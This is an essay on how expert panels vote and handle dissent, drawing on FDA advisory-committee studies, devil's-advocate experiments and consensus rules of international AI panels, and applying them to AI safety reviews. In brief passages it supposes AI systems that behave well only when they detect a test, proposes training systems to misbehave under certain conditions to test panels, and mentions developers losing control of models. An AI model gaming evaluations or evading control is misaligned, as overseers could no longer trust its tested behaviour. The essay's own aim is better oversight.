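The largest study of the change, *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, covers 1,091 questions put to a vote at 563 meetings between 1999 and 2016. About 45% of votes were unanimous when members voted in turn and 26% when they voted all at once. After the researchers adjusted for product type, committee make-up and question wording, the fall was from 44.5% to 32.1%, so those factors accounted for about a third of the raw drop. Newham and Midjord studied 813 questions from 1996 to 2014 and found a fall from 48% to 29%.

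The drop in unanimity may be an artefact of abstentions. Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*, report that abstentions rose from 0.5% to 4% of votes after the change, and the larger study does not count a vote as unanimous if even one member abstains. But Newham and Midjord count only yes and no votes and find an equally large drop.

Taken at face value, these figures mean that roughly three or four in ten of the old unanimous votes would have had at least one dissenter or abstainer under the new rule. This matters because the FDA follows 97% of unanimous recommendations but 82% of those that only a majority supports.

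### Herding at the vote

Newham and Midjord think members were herding. In their model, each member forms a private assessment of the drug and votes yes if she is confident enough that it deserves approval. Some members rely only on their own assessment, and others also consider earlier votes. The votes after 2007 show how often members agree when nobody can follow anyone else. The order of the yes and no votes before 2007 then helps to show how much members followed earlier votes.

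They estimate that about half of the members were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes went the other way. But only 9% of the votes cast in turn were herd votes, meaning votes that the member would have cast differently without hearing the others. Herd votes were less common than the willingness to cast them because a member's own assessment usually agrees with the votes she has just heard.

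Nine per cent amounts to roughly one herd vote per question, since the committees cast about thirteen votes on each. One vote is enough to turn a twelve-to-one split into unanimity. When Newham and Midjord simulated committees with this amount of herding, unanimous votes were 14 to 16 percentage points more common under the old rule, not far from the 19 points in the real records.

People rarely admit to following others, but a member of the lung-drug committee came close in 2003. Urfalino and Costa quote the member as saying that everyone's answer should really be no, given the reservations they had expressed. The member then voted yes, with conditions, "to go along with what I have heard here so far", and the committee's vote was unanimous. However, the member may have been deferring to colleagues about what the question meant rather than about the drug.

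### Better discussion before the vote

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* offers a different explanation, in which most of the effect arises before anyone votes. A member who votes in turn can expect to hear some of her colleagues' votes and reasons without asking, so she has less need to ask for their views during the discussion than she would if everyone voted at once.

To test this, the researchers had software place every word in the transcripts on a map with 100 dimensions, where words of similar meaning lie close together. They then measured how widely each meeting's words were spread over the map. The spread jumped after 2007, by about 3.3% per dimension on average. Members also addressed 9.9% of questions to a named colleague, up from 8.0%. Talking time became more even, and speakers differed less in how much confidence and status their language conveyed.

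The researchers attribute 52.5% of the fall in unanimity to this broader discussion. Once they account for it, the remaining effect of the voting rule is no longer statistically significant. This does not rule out herding, because their plausible range for the remaining effect runs from a slight effect in the opposite direction to more than the whole effect they set out to explain.

The word map is also an indirect measure. A discussion can cover more subjects without anyone mentioning a fact that only she knows, and those are the facts panels most often miss. Members who already disagree will probably raise more subjects, so disagreement may cause some of the variety rather than result from it. Newham and Midjord's model, by contrast, leaves out discussion, so if the new rule did make members question each other more, some of the effect could be wrongly counted as an end to herding.

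Seating offers a sharper test. Under the old rule, the first member to vote had no earlier votes to wait for, while the last would hear all of them. If the chance to wait made people passive, members at the end of the order should have asked fewer questions than those at the start, and the gap should have closed after 2007. The test would be imperfect because committees sometimes reversed the order from one question to the next.

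### Votes with conditions attached

The 2007 reform also changed how members expressed their votes. Before that, they voted aloud and could add conditions. Urfalino and Costa looked at 38 questions from the last two and a half years of oral voting and found that committees often counted "yes, but" as yes, even when the condition changed the question. In February 2005, a committee voted 17 to 15 that the evidence supported selling Vioxx again. Four of the 17 had said yes only with conditions, such as a lower dose or use only in children. Without those four, the vote would have been 15 to 13 against.

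This was the only one of the 38 outcomes that the conditions could have reversed. The conditions may matter more for unanimity. Members who used to say "yes, but" now have to press one button, and some will press "no" or abstain. Part of the fall in unanimous votes may therefore come from doubts that members had always voiced but that the tally did not record.

A panel can adopt simultaneous voting without knowing which explanation is right, but the best way to run the vote depends on the explanation. If herding was the whole problem, the panel only has to hide the votes until everyone has cast one. If the benefit comes from better discussion, members have to know the rule when the meeting starts, and the FDA tells chairs in its guidance to announce it then. If hidden conditions were the problem, the panel should give members somewhere to write them down when they vote.

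In 1992 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine considered a proposal that advisory committee members vote on a scale, such as one to nine. It found the idea intriguing but "too novel and formalistic", and preferred votes that forced members to choose. Members of the panel of twelve do both, giving a probability before they vote.

### Who speaks first

Simultaneous voting does not stop the first speakers from shaping the discussion. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, a study led by David Broniatowski, examined meetings of the FDA's panel on heart and circulation devices from 1997 to 2005. Members whose seats meant they spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority. This held whether the panel voted in turn or all at once, though the evidence for simultaneous votes was weaker.

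The seating study included only votes that had a minority, so it left out any vote in which everyone followed the first voters. Its finding therefore doesn't necessarily contradict Newham and Midjord, even though members who herd should join the majority more often the later they vote.

A likely explanation is that early speakers persuade some undecided members, so the eventual majority tends to agree with them. Late speakers may hold their views just as firmly but have fewer people left to convince. The study cannot rule out that certain kinds of people sat at the end of the table, but Newham and Midjord found no link between voting order and members' education or whether they were regulars.

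A panel that discusses a list of topics can easily deal with this by starting with a different member for each topic. Circulating written reasons beforehand, as the panel of twelve does, should help too.

### Did the committees judge better?

A committee that splits more often is not necessarily more accurate. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* therefore follows 215 new drugs that a committee recommended and the FDA approved, and counts those that later proved more dangerous or less effective than the committee thought. A boxed warning is the most serious warning the FDA requires on a drug's label.

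| What happened after approval | Committee voted in turn | Committee voted at once |
|---|---|---|
| The drug left the market because of safety or poor efficacy | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| A drug with no boxed warning at approval received one later | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
| A drug with a boxed warning at approval received a stronger one | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

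The committees achieved this without rejecting a larger share of drugs. They recommended 67% of the new drugs they reviewed before the change and 72% after it. The study cannot show whether they turned away good drugs, because drugs that never go on sale have no record to examine.

There were only eleven withdrawals, and if the voting rule had made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this favourable to the new rule about one time in ten. The fall in later boxed warnings is much too large to be explained by chance.

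Problems with later drugs have also had less time to emerge. The researchers allowed for this with a model that compares drugs after equal time on the market. It estimated the rate of new boxed warnings for later drugs at about a sixteenth of the earlier rate, a far bigger difference than in the raw percentages. But the model adjusts for more than a dozen features of each meeting using only 20 warnings, so the direction of the estimate is more reliable than its size. The result for withdrawals also favours the new rule but is not statistically significant. The result for stronger warnings favours the old rule but is too uncertain to mean much.

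Later warnings may have declined partly because more drugs carried a boxed warning from the start. The share of approved drugs that did so rose from 39% to 53%. The researchers see this as a sign that committees were identifying risks sooner, and they may be right. But the FDA decides what goes on the label and had its own reasons to warn early after the Vioxx scandal. Across all 215 drugs, 29% of the earlier ones and 14% of the later ones received a new or stronger boxed warning after approval, a smaller decline than the drop from 33% to 9%.

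### What else changed

Every committee was supposed to switch at the same time, so none kept the old rule to serve as a comparison. Any other change around 2007 might explain the results.

Much else changed in the same period. The FDA tightened its limits on members' financial ties, and FDA Law Blog's *FDA Takes Several Steps to Strengthen the Advisory Committee Process* describes a draft rule on disclosing them that came out within weeks of the draft on voting. The researchers' results held when they adjusted for the value of members' conflicts of interest. They also held when the analysis was limited to the three years on either side of the voting change, to meetings under the same chair, or to committees where three quarters of the members had served both before and after it. Public interest in the committees, measured by Google searches and *Wall Street Journal* coverage, did not change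 significantly.

These checks are more convincing for votes and discussions than for what later happened to the drugs. They do not test whether the FDA changed how readily it issues warnings. The mix of drugs may also have changed. Committees reviewed 116 new drugs in the study's years before the voting change and 215 in a similar period after it, and in 2008 the agency drafted guidance on which matters to refer to them (FDA's *Draft Guidance for the Public and the Food and Drug Administration Staff* (2008)). If the FDA had begun to send committees less doubtful drugs, fewer would have failed later under either voting rule. But easier cases should also have produced more unanimous votes, and there were fewer.

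Another flaw probably makes the effect look too small. The seating study found simultaneous votes on a device panel before 2007, which the larger study may have counted as votes in turn. Citeline's *Stand Up and Be Counted* reported that some committees were slow to adopt the new rule, so the larger study may also have counted some later votes in turn as simultaneous. Both errors would mix the two kinds of vote and hide some of the difference between them.

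There is therefore good evidence that simultaneous voting reduced unanimity, and fair evidence that it improved discussion. It plausibly made drugs safer too, but the FDA's wider response to Vioxx could account for much of the improvement in safety.

### Secret only until cast

FDA votes stay secret only until members have cast them. The agency rejected permanent secrecy because it wants the public to know each expert's opinion. A member can no longer copy her neighbour's vote, but she knows that the company, the press and her colleagues will see her own minutes later. Simultaneous voting gives her little protection if she fears their reaction.

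Whether a permanently secret ballot would help depends on the kind of pressure a member faces, a distinction Urfalino and Costa take from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. Secrecy frees a researcher who worries that a company will stop inviting her to run trials if it learns how she voted. A member who owns shares in the company gains from approval whether or not the vote is secret, so secrecy would only hide the connection. Urfalino and Costa argue that the FDA and its critics both favour open votes because they think mainly of the shareholder's kind of interest. They add that secrecy fails whenever the vote is unanimous, since everyone then knows how everyone voted.

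Many specialists in advanced AI are in the researcher's position because they have few possible employers. A panel could exclude shareholders and publish the tally and the reasons without members' names. Outsiders could not then check whether members with ties to the developer voted as a bloc, so someone independent would have to keep a record of who voted which way and examine it.

### From drugs to AI systems

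Newham and Midjord's findings suggest that herding could be worse on an AI panel. In their simulations, voting in turn does most harm when members' private information is unreliable. They estimate that an FDA committee member's private assessment is wrong about 20% of the time, and specialists judging a new kind of AI system may well be wrong more often. Everyone on a newly formed AI panel would also be new to the job, and Newham and Midjord estimate that 55% of temporary members, whom the FDA brings in for particular meetings, take earlier votes into account, compared with 38% of regular members.

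Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, studied 361 FDA meetings held from 2007 onwards and found that cutting the time for questions generally makes recommendations much less accurate. Committees learned more from presenters' answers than from their prepared talks, and the answers were less favourable to approval. Most committees keep asking questions until nearly everyone is ready to stop, which makes it hard for a majority to silence a dissenter. But the model assumes that all members learn the same things at the same time, so it cannot detect members who keep an observation to themselves. An AI panel should still copy the long question session, because a developer's staff have less control over their answers than over their slides.

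The evidence from drug withdrawals is the least applicable to AI panels. A drug can stay on sale for decades while doctors report harm, so a regulator that approved it wrongly may eventually find out. Developers often replace an AI system within months, before a rare fault appears. If the fault is that the system behaves well only under test, the first clear sign could be the accident the panel was meant to prevent. A government could therefore run its AI panel for years without learning whether the voting rule improved its judgements.

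It could learn sooner, without waiting for a disaster, by testing panels on systems with known faults. Engineers could deliberately train a system to misbehave in certain conditions, then give the same file to twenty panels, with half voting in turn and half all at once. Twenty panels would be too few to detect a small difference, but the experiment would have the control group that the FDA's reform lacked.

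## Devil's advocates, red teams and real dissenters

Simultaneous voting protects doubts members already have. If twelve members have read the same reassuring file and believe it, the vote will show only that they agree. To find out whether they have missed something, the panel needs someone to make the case against the system. It can assign a member to do this or include people who already doubt the system is safe.

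### Assigned critics

A devil's advocate argues against the option that the group favours, whatever his or her own view. The Catholic Church created the office in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood and ended it in its traditional form in 1983, as the psychologist Charlan Nemeth recounts in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). When the Church later considered Mother Teresa, it asked the writer Christopher Hitchens to argue against her. He had already called her a fraud, so he was arguing his own view.

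In dialectical inquiry, the critic also has to defend a rival plan, and some groups set up two teams to argue for opposite plans. A red team is a separate group that tries to defeat the plan. AI companies use the same term for people who try to make a system misbehave, but a panel's red team would attack the panel's reasons for clearing the system. In a premortem, a technique developed by the psychologist Gary Klein, members imagine that the decision has ended in disaster and each write down why.

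Devil's advocates and red teams raise objections because someone has asked for them, whereas authentic dissenters, such as Hitchens, believe what they are saying.

### Better than no criticism

In 1990 the management researcher Charles Schwenk published a meta-analysis of the experiments on devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, sum up more than twenty years of such research and report that groups using either technique did better than groups that worked from an expert's advice without built-in conflict. Which technique a group uses seems to matter less. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate worked from better assumptions than groups using dialectical inquiry,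 but took longer to finish their plans.

This research supports having some criticism rather than none, but it does not show that disagreement caused the improvement. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, point out that these techniques also impose a structure on the discussion, which may help by itself.

An assigned critic can also help a group whose members hold different facts. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) gave groups a murder mystery set up as a hidden profile. Some groups discussed it freely, while others included a devil's advocate who was told to question assumptions, probe the group's reasoning and encourage people to think differently. Groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions but also had more personal conflict. Waddell and colleagues warn that the gain may shrink when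 the evidence known to every member is more misleading.

The experimenters did not observe what the critics did, so they cannot say which part of the job helped. In other research, Roberto (2012) found in *Devil's Advocates* that critics are more useful when they get people to explore new options than when they only criticize existing ones.

### A critic whom everyone knows to be acting

Nemeth ran two experiments that count against assigned critics. In the first, four people separated by partitions communicated by computer. Each decided how much compensation an injured person should receive, and all of them chose less than $150,000. They then read comments that the experimenters had written in advance but attributed to the other three. In some sessions, all three appeared to agree with the participant. In others, one appeared to argue for a much higher sum, with the same arguments presented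 either as a sincere opinion or as those of a devil's advocate appointed by the experimenter.

Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate came up with more arguments for the position they already held.

Nemeth and two colleagues published the second experiment in 2001. Groups discussed a management problem on screen for eight rounds, and an accomplice typed the same dissenting comments in every group. In some groups she appeared sincere. In others she played devil's advocate, and the members either did not know her real opinion, knew she agreed with them, or knew she believed what she was arguing. Members who faced the sincere dissenter then came up with more solutions, and more creative ones. The devil's advocate did not have this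 effect in any of the three conditions, even when members knew she believed her arguments.

Nemeth's explanation is that someone playing a role shows no courage and can't be persuaded to change her mind. Her listeners therefore have little reason to test their arguments against hers. They may just rehearse their replies and end the meeting more confident than they began it.

These experiments measured thoughts and ideas, not whether anyone reached the right answer. The critic also followed a script, so she could not respond to what people said. Waddell's critics could ask questions, and solving their task required clues that other members held. An assigned critic may therefore do more good by asking colleagues what they know than by arguing a case that everyone knows she was assigned. This inference would reconcile the two sets of results, but the experiments differ in many other ways.

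Nemeth's second experiment also suggests that it is a mistake for a chair to respond to a panel's only real doubter by appointing her devil's advocate, because the others can then treat her concern as part of the role.

### Members who already disagree

An earlier experiment by Schulz-Hardt and two colleagues, *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), directly compared real dissent with a devil's advocate. It put 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all three members had privately chosen the same option, and in others one member disagreed. Some groups also used a devil's advocate. Groups that agree tend to look for information that supports their choice, and a member who really disagreed reduced this tendency more than a devil's advocate did. Part of the reason was that real disagreement lowered confidence, and people who are less sure of their choice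 have more reason to look for evidence against it.

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) tested whether disagreement also leads to better decisions. Groups of three students chose one of four candidates for an airline pilot job. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and the others each had four good and six bad. The experimenters split this information into a hidden profile. Each student first made a private choice, and the experimenters used these choices to form groups that agreed or disagreed.

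| Members' private choices | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, and nobody preferred the best candidate | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Members had read all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Disagreement helped even when everyone started out wrong, but only 26% of these groups succeeded, compared with 7% of groups that agreed, and the difference is only just statistically significant. A two-to-one split helped as much as a three-way split. The groups also knew that one candidate was clearly the best, which no AI panel can assume about its options.

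Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for groups that agreed. They mentioned 71% of the facts instead of 54%, repeated them more often, and gave somewhat less attention to the facts that everybody already had. This led them to talk more about the candidate nobody had chosen. In one of the groups that agreed, members stated their preferences, saw that they matched, and stopped without mentioning any facts.

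Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2007) explain in *Group Decision-Making under Conditions of Distributed Knowledge* that the longer a group talks, the more likely the next new fact is to be one that only a single member knows, because the shared facts eventually run out. A group that agrees early stops before it reaches those facts. Professional experience does not seem to prevent this. The paper reports that groups without special help, including groups of senior practitioners, mostly solve hidden profiles between 0% and 30% of the time.

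In the 1985 caucus experiment, by contrast, groups with conflicting information did no better than the others. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues think this is because the members of many of these groups did not disagree. At most 15 of the 57 groups had the pattern of preferences the experimenters intended.

### Training instead of dissent

Klocke (2007), in *How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups*, tested whether training could replace disagreement. He gave a version of the pilot task to 30 groups of three people who knew each other. Some groups first did one of two versions of a jigsaw puzzle designed to teach them about a common mistake. In one, each member built a house in a different colour, and the group then found that it could complete the house only in a colour nobody had used. The experimenter explained that first preferences can mislead a group in the same way. The other showed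 the importance of pieces that only one person held.

Both kinds of training led groups to mention more facts, and the first also reduced the time they spent exchanging preferences, but neither improved their decisions. Disagreement improved decisions only in groups without training, and the evidence for that is weak because it comes from comparing five groups with five others.

The amount of information a group discussed had almost no connection with the quality of its decision. Groups did better when their members gave weight to facts that only one person knew and to facts that contradicted their own first choice. Real disagreement seems to reduce the tendency to discount such facts. In Klocke's groups, members who disagreed argued more one-sidedly for their own candidates but judged the evidence more evenly. He suggests this is because each candidate had a supporter, so everybody heard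 facts against their own choice.

Klocke also lists simpler methods that improved decisions in earlier experiments. In one, groups first discussed a proposal that nearly all members disliked, which put them in the habit of criticising. In another, the experimenters told members who was the expert on what. Groups that met face to face also did better when they had to rank all the options instead of picking one. An AI panel could rank "release", "release with limits", "delay" and "refuse".

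### Why a panel might still appoint a critic

Assigned critics take less risk than real dissenters. Ellerman (2025) argues in *Devil's Advocacy Within Organisations* that people who oppose a plan may be too cautious or too vulnerable to say so, and that an official critic can collect and present their objections. He suggests rotating the role so that nobody gets a reputation for always saying no.

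Ellerman also notes that the role can become a ritual, that the critic may learn to raise only minor objections the leadership is happy to hear, and that the other members may feel criticism is no longer their job. The role does not protect the critic completely either, since Waddell's groups had more personal conflict when they used a devil's advocate.

A panel can also assign a critic when none of its members actually disagrees. For a single decision, a sponsor who knows the candidates' views can choose people who disagree, but a standing panel has to work with the members it has, and they may all agree.

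The evidence suggests a few ways to make the role more useful. The critic can present the unsigned objections that members wrote before the meeting, and say that they are sincere. This combines the protection of the role with doubts that someone actually holds. The critic can also do the job thoroughly, as in an investment firm that Nemeth describes in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. After choosing a stock, the firm's staff spend several days writing out why the choice is wrong and then answer questions about it. She thinks this comes close to real dissent, though it is one firm's practice, not an experiment. A premortem, like the first form that the panel of twelve fills in, makes everyone criticise, so nobody stands out.

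A devil's advocate may also work better alongside real disagreement. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009), groups of three divided money between two alternatives over a series of decisions, to test whether they would stick with a losing choice. Groups were less likely to do so when their members had disagreed beforehand and they also used a devil's advocate. An AI panel that reviews one system after every update could make the same mistake if it has already cleared the system four times.

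### Choosing the members and the chair

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues advise organisations to put people who already disagree on the same committee. They prefer several different opinions to one dissenter facing a united majority. With several opinions, dissenters are under less pressure to conform, and somebody is more likely to start with the right answer. For an AI panel, the sponsor would have to judge candidates' opinions from what they have published, since nobody has yet seen the evidence on the new system. If most candidates are alarmed about AI, the sponsor should look for people who are not.

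Disagreement can harm a group. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite several studies in which teams with more conflict performed worse and were less satisfied, although other researchers thought that a little conflict was useful. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues add that disagreement can make members withdraw from the task or from the group. That should matter less on a panel that breaks up after one report than in a team that works together for years. A more serious danger is that the sponsor will choose dissenters who are easy to dismiss.

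The chair can affect whether dissenters speak. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite a 1998 experiment by James Larson and colleagues in which some leaders invited participation and others directed the group. When the leader's own information pointed to the wrong option, groups made better decisions under a leader who invited participation. A chair cannot know in advance whether his information is misleading, so it is safest to give his own view last. He can still ask questions, but he should question the claims he finds convincing as closely as the ones he doubts, or members will work out his opinion before he states it.

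### Language models as critics

A language model can raise objections at any hour and has no career to protect. In 2024 Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues tested a language model as a critic in groups that had received a recommendation from another AI model. The critic argued against either that recommendation or the majority's opinion. When it argued against the recommendation, groups showed some signs of becoming better at judging when to rely on the advice. The facilitator in Córdova's trial did other things besides criticize, so that trial cannot show how much the criticism contributed.

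If Nemeth is right about role-players, people may discount a model's objections even more, because nobody thinks the model risks anything by raising them. This matters less when people can check the objection. If the model points out that the developer's file contains no test with the logs switched off, anyone can check the file, so it doesn't matter whether the model believes the objection.

The larger worry is that members may all consult the same model, which would have the same effect as a fault missing from the file they all read. If there is a one in five chance that the model misses the fault and reassures all ten members of the candid panel, the likelihood ratio for a unanimous "safe" falls from 58 to 4.7. A model that acts as the panel's critic would miss the same fault, and its failure to find anything would look like further evidence of safety.

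Members can reduce this risk by writing down their first position before they consult any model, and by using models from different companies, preferably excluding the developer under review. Those models learn from much of the same text, so their mistakes will still overlap. The first form could ask which model each member used, because ten reports that rely on the same model should count for much less than ten independent ones.

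### Two panels of twelve

Suppose two panels of twelve judge the faulty system from the first section. On one panel, all twelve lean towards "safe", and the chair appoints the statistician as devil's advocate. On the other, ten lean towards "safe", but the engineer and a security specialist have already disagreed in writing.

The statistician reads the file again and argues that the system may have recognised the tests. A colleague replies that the developer removed the obvious cues. The statistician has done her job, everyone expects her to vote "safe", and the panel moves on. On the second panel, the engineer does not accept that answer, because it does not explain why the system behaved differently in four of her six runs. The security specialist is worried by a gap in a log, but he turns out to be wrong, because a faulty clock caused it. While the panel is checking the log, however, another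 member mentions a strange entry that he had thought too minor to report.

As a rough estimate from the pilot experiment, an assigned critic would have to nearly quadruple the success rate of groups that agreed on the wrong answer just to match groups with mistaken dissenters. Those groups had three members. Two dissenters facing ten colleagues would be under more pressure than one facing two, but they would have each other's support, which made a large difference to Asch's students.

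The second panel also tells its sponsor more, because a sceptic's change of mind is evidence. Suppose each sceptic decides independently and, by the end, has a 50% chance of accepting a safe system and a 10% chance of accepting an unsafe one.

| Sceptics persuaded | If the system is safe | If it is unsafe | Ratio in favour of "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 25% | 1% | 25 |
| One | 50% | 18% | 2.8 |
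| Neither | 25% | 81% | 0.3 |

If the second sceptic follows the first, the ratio when both are persuaded is only 5. The sponsor still learns much more from this than from the devil's advocate. If the statistician would vote "safe" 95% of the time for a safe system and 85% of the time for an unsafe one, a "safe" vote from her has a ratio of 1.1.

Sceptics who would vote the same way regardless of the evidence are no more informative than a role-player. Before the panel sees the developer's file, the sponsor could ask each sceptic to write down which test results would persuade them. Someone who cannot name any may still ask useful questions, but their vote will provide little information about the system.

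A panel that turns out to have no sceptics could invite an outside specialist who doubts the system to join its last week of meetings. It would be better to do this every time, because if the panel invited a doubter only when everyone agreed, members could infer from the invitation that nobody else had objected.

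## Consensus rules, the chair and minority statements

Suppose the engineer on the panel of twelve has presented her six runs, her colleagues have questioned her for a week, and she still thinks the system is unsafe. Nobody has silenced her, but whether the minister hears of her view now depends on the panel's rules on who settles the report's wording, how many members must agree to it, and whether she may publish a minority statement, a text in which members explain where and why they disagree with the report.

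### The chair's last word

Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. An advisory panel of government nominees comments on the drafts. Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair has the final say on the scope, the choice of writers and every word of the text. He first tries to bring the panel to agreement on disputed points, and if that fails he decides himself. Panel members who still disagree after seeing a near-final draft may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

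Under this arrangement, no single member can block the report, and readers can still learn that someone objected. But only the government nominees have the right to a footnote. The writers and senior advisers share public credit for the text but have no way to dissent from it under the rules, although some of them know the evidence better than any nominee. The rules also don't specify who writes a footnote or how long it can be, so a three-page objection could appear as "some experts disagree".

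These rules covered only the two editions of the first report, and the government planned to update them before any later report. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the advisory panel "provided technical feedback only". This phrase makes clear that the nominees' governments are not endorsing any policy, but it describes a narrower job than debating the report's conclusions.

A member's own appendix can be the most useful part of a report. In 1986 the physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission on the Challenger accident and wrote a separate account of how NASA judged the shuttle's reliability. Working engineers thought roughly one flight in 100 would end in the loss of the shuttle, while managers put the figure at one in 100,000. Feynman later said he had threatened to take his name off the commission's report unless it included his text unaltered. The commission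 printed it as an appendix. Over the whole program, NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, or about one in 68.

People remember this case because Feynman was right, so it is not evidence of how often minority statements are right. He was able to publish his because he had a Nobel Prize, a public following and no career in the space industry. A junior member with the same findings could hardly have made that threat, so she would need a right to publish that does not depend on the chair's goodwill.

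### A "broad consensus" of forty

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its first report in July 2026. According to the disclaimer, the text represents "a broad consensus among its members", and "no member is expected to endorse every single point". The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral" agreement, where the drafters presumably meant "unanimous". The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, which proposed the panel, had used nearly the same sentences, with the same error, in *Governing AI for Humanity*. It called its agreement a "majority consensus", which implies that there was a minority.

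The newer formula could describe a panel in which one member dislikes a statistic or one in which fifteen of the forty reject a main finding. The report warns, for instance, that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking. A government deciding whether to act on that warning cannot tell whether all forty members support it or only twenty-five.

Tucker and colleagues object that the panel published a "smoothed broad consensus" despite its mandate to document disagreements as well as consensus. They want it to state what share of members makes a consensus, how it treats minority positions and, where scientists differ, what evidence or reasoning supports each view. The report does list questions on which the evidence is thin or forecasts diverge, such as how AI will affect jobs and how far it helps people to make biological weapons. The complaint is stronger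 about disagreement among the panel's own members, which the report describes much less. The members had only three months, one three-day meeting in person and about sixty online meetings to produce the whole text.

Oweke explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague founding resolution, so the panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to work out its procedures. The United Nations FAQ covers members' conflicts of interest but not how the panel resolves disagreements. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, the next annual report will go to a meeting of governments in May 2027, so members still have time to agree on a rule for resolving disagreements before they draft it. Ahmed's reporting on their donors gives them another reason to do so, because a published rule would make it easier to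 show that nobody with money at stake had an objection removed.

### Majorities and silence in the EU's panel

The European Union has more detailed rules for the panel of sixty independent experts that the European Commission appointed in June 2026 to help it enforce the EU's AI Act. The panel can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning about the risks of a general-purpose AI model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of all members, or 31 of the sixty, to send an alert. A member who is ill or undecided therefore has the same effect as one who votes against. Thirty experts who thought a model dangerous could not send an alert, and the regulation does not provide for them to publish a minority statement instead. Their duty of confidentiality would also limit what they could say in public.

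The regulation also allows the panel to vote by "silence procedure", in which a proposal passes unless someone objects before a deadline. Diplomats use this to save time on routine business. It would be a poor choice for a finding about safety, because it counts every unvoiced doubt as agreement.

Other thresholds are much lower. Three members can ask the chair for a hearing with outside witnesses, and a third of the panel can authorise a request for a developer's documents, although the AI Office may refuse it. A minority that cannot win the vote can therefore still seek evidence that might change the result, and for the engineer, getting the developer's logs could be more useful than a footnote.

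These powers may already matter, because the European Commission convened a special meeting of the panel on 9 October 2026 to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of their models.

Agreement among the three panels would not amount to three separate confirmations, because Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and is a member of the EU's. The UN report also cites the International AI Safety Report for one of its main points, that by the time clear evidence of a danger arrives, it may be too late to act.

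### The case for one voice

There are good reasons for a panel to agree on a single text. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, argue that governments need a settled account of the science before they can build lasting policy on it, and that without one, AI policies are liable to be scrapped and rewritten. They cite the debate over genetically modified crops, which moved on to ethics and economics after scientific bodies agreed, following decades of study, that the approved crops were no riskier to health than conventional ones. There is also a political reason, since a minister who receives one report with three minority statements can pick whichever suits a decision she has already made.

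The history in the same paper also limits the argument. Agreement about the crops came after a long process in which different kinds of study reached the same result. Velasco and colleagues accept that scientists have not yet reached consensus on what AI is and what it can do. If the field has not agreed, a panel that writes as though it had gives governments an account that new evidence can easily overturn.

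In courts, the argument for speaking with one voice is different. The Court of Justice of the European Union publishes a single judgment and never reveals who disagreed. Its judges serve six-year terms that governments may renew, and secrecy prevents a government from denying a judge another term because of a vote. The legal scholars Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack argued in 2017 that an international court has to give up at least part of one of three things: the independence of its judges, governments' power to decline to reappoint them, and the public's ability to see how each one voted.

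Panels face the same trade-off. The EU's experts serve two-year renewable terms, so an expert who signed a minority statement against the Commission's wishes would need the Commission to reappoint her within two years. Unsigned statements or a single non-renewable term would protect her.

### What the climate panel left out

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the usual model for global scientific consensus. Scientists assess the research, and governments then approve the summary line by line. Velasco and colleagues credit this approval process with winning the support of 195 governments, but warn that it also lets governments soften what the summary emphasises. A group of scientists who knew the process well worried instead about agreement among the scientists themselves.

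In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues argued that the IPCC's search for consensus had drawn attention to the part of sea-level rise that everyone could calculate. The IPCC's 2001 report projected a rise of 9 to 88 centimetres by 2100, and its 2007 report projected 18 to 59 centimetres by the last decade of the century. The new range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice into the sea, so its lower maximum did not mean that the worst case had become milder. Existing models could not reproduce what satellites had begun to show in Greenland and Antarctica, and the scientists had no agreed way to put a number on it. Oppenheimer and his colleagues wanted the panel to give as much attention to the extremes, and to use several methods, including the separate judgements of individual experts.

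The IPCC's 2007 report did mention the omission and warned that it could not provide an upper bound, but people quote ranges without their caveats. The 2021 report dealt with the problem differently, by following its likely range with a statement that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high. Even authors who thought such a rise highly improbable could sign this statement, because it claimed only that nobody could exclude one.

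An AI panel could easily repeat the 2007 mistake. Its members might agree on how likely a system is to fail in the conditions the developer tested, but not on how to estimate what it does when it detects no test. If their report gave only the agreed figure, it would leave out the danger the engineer described.

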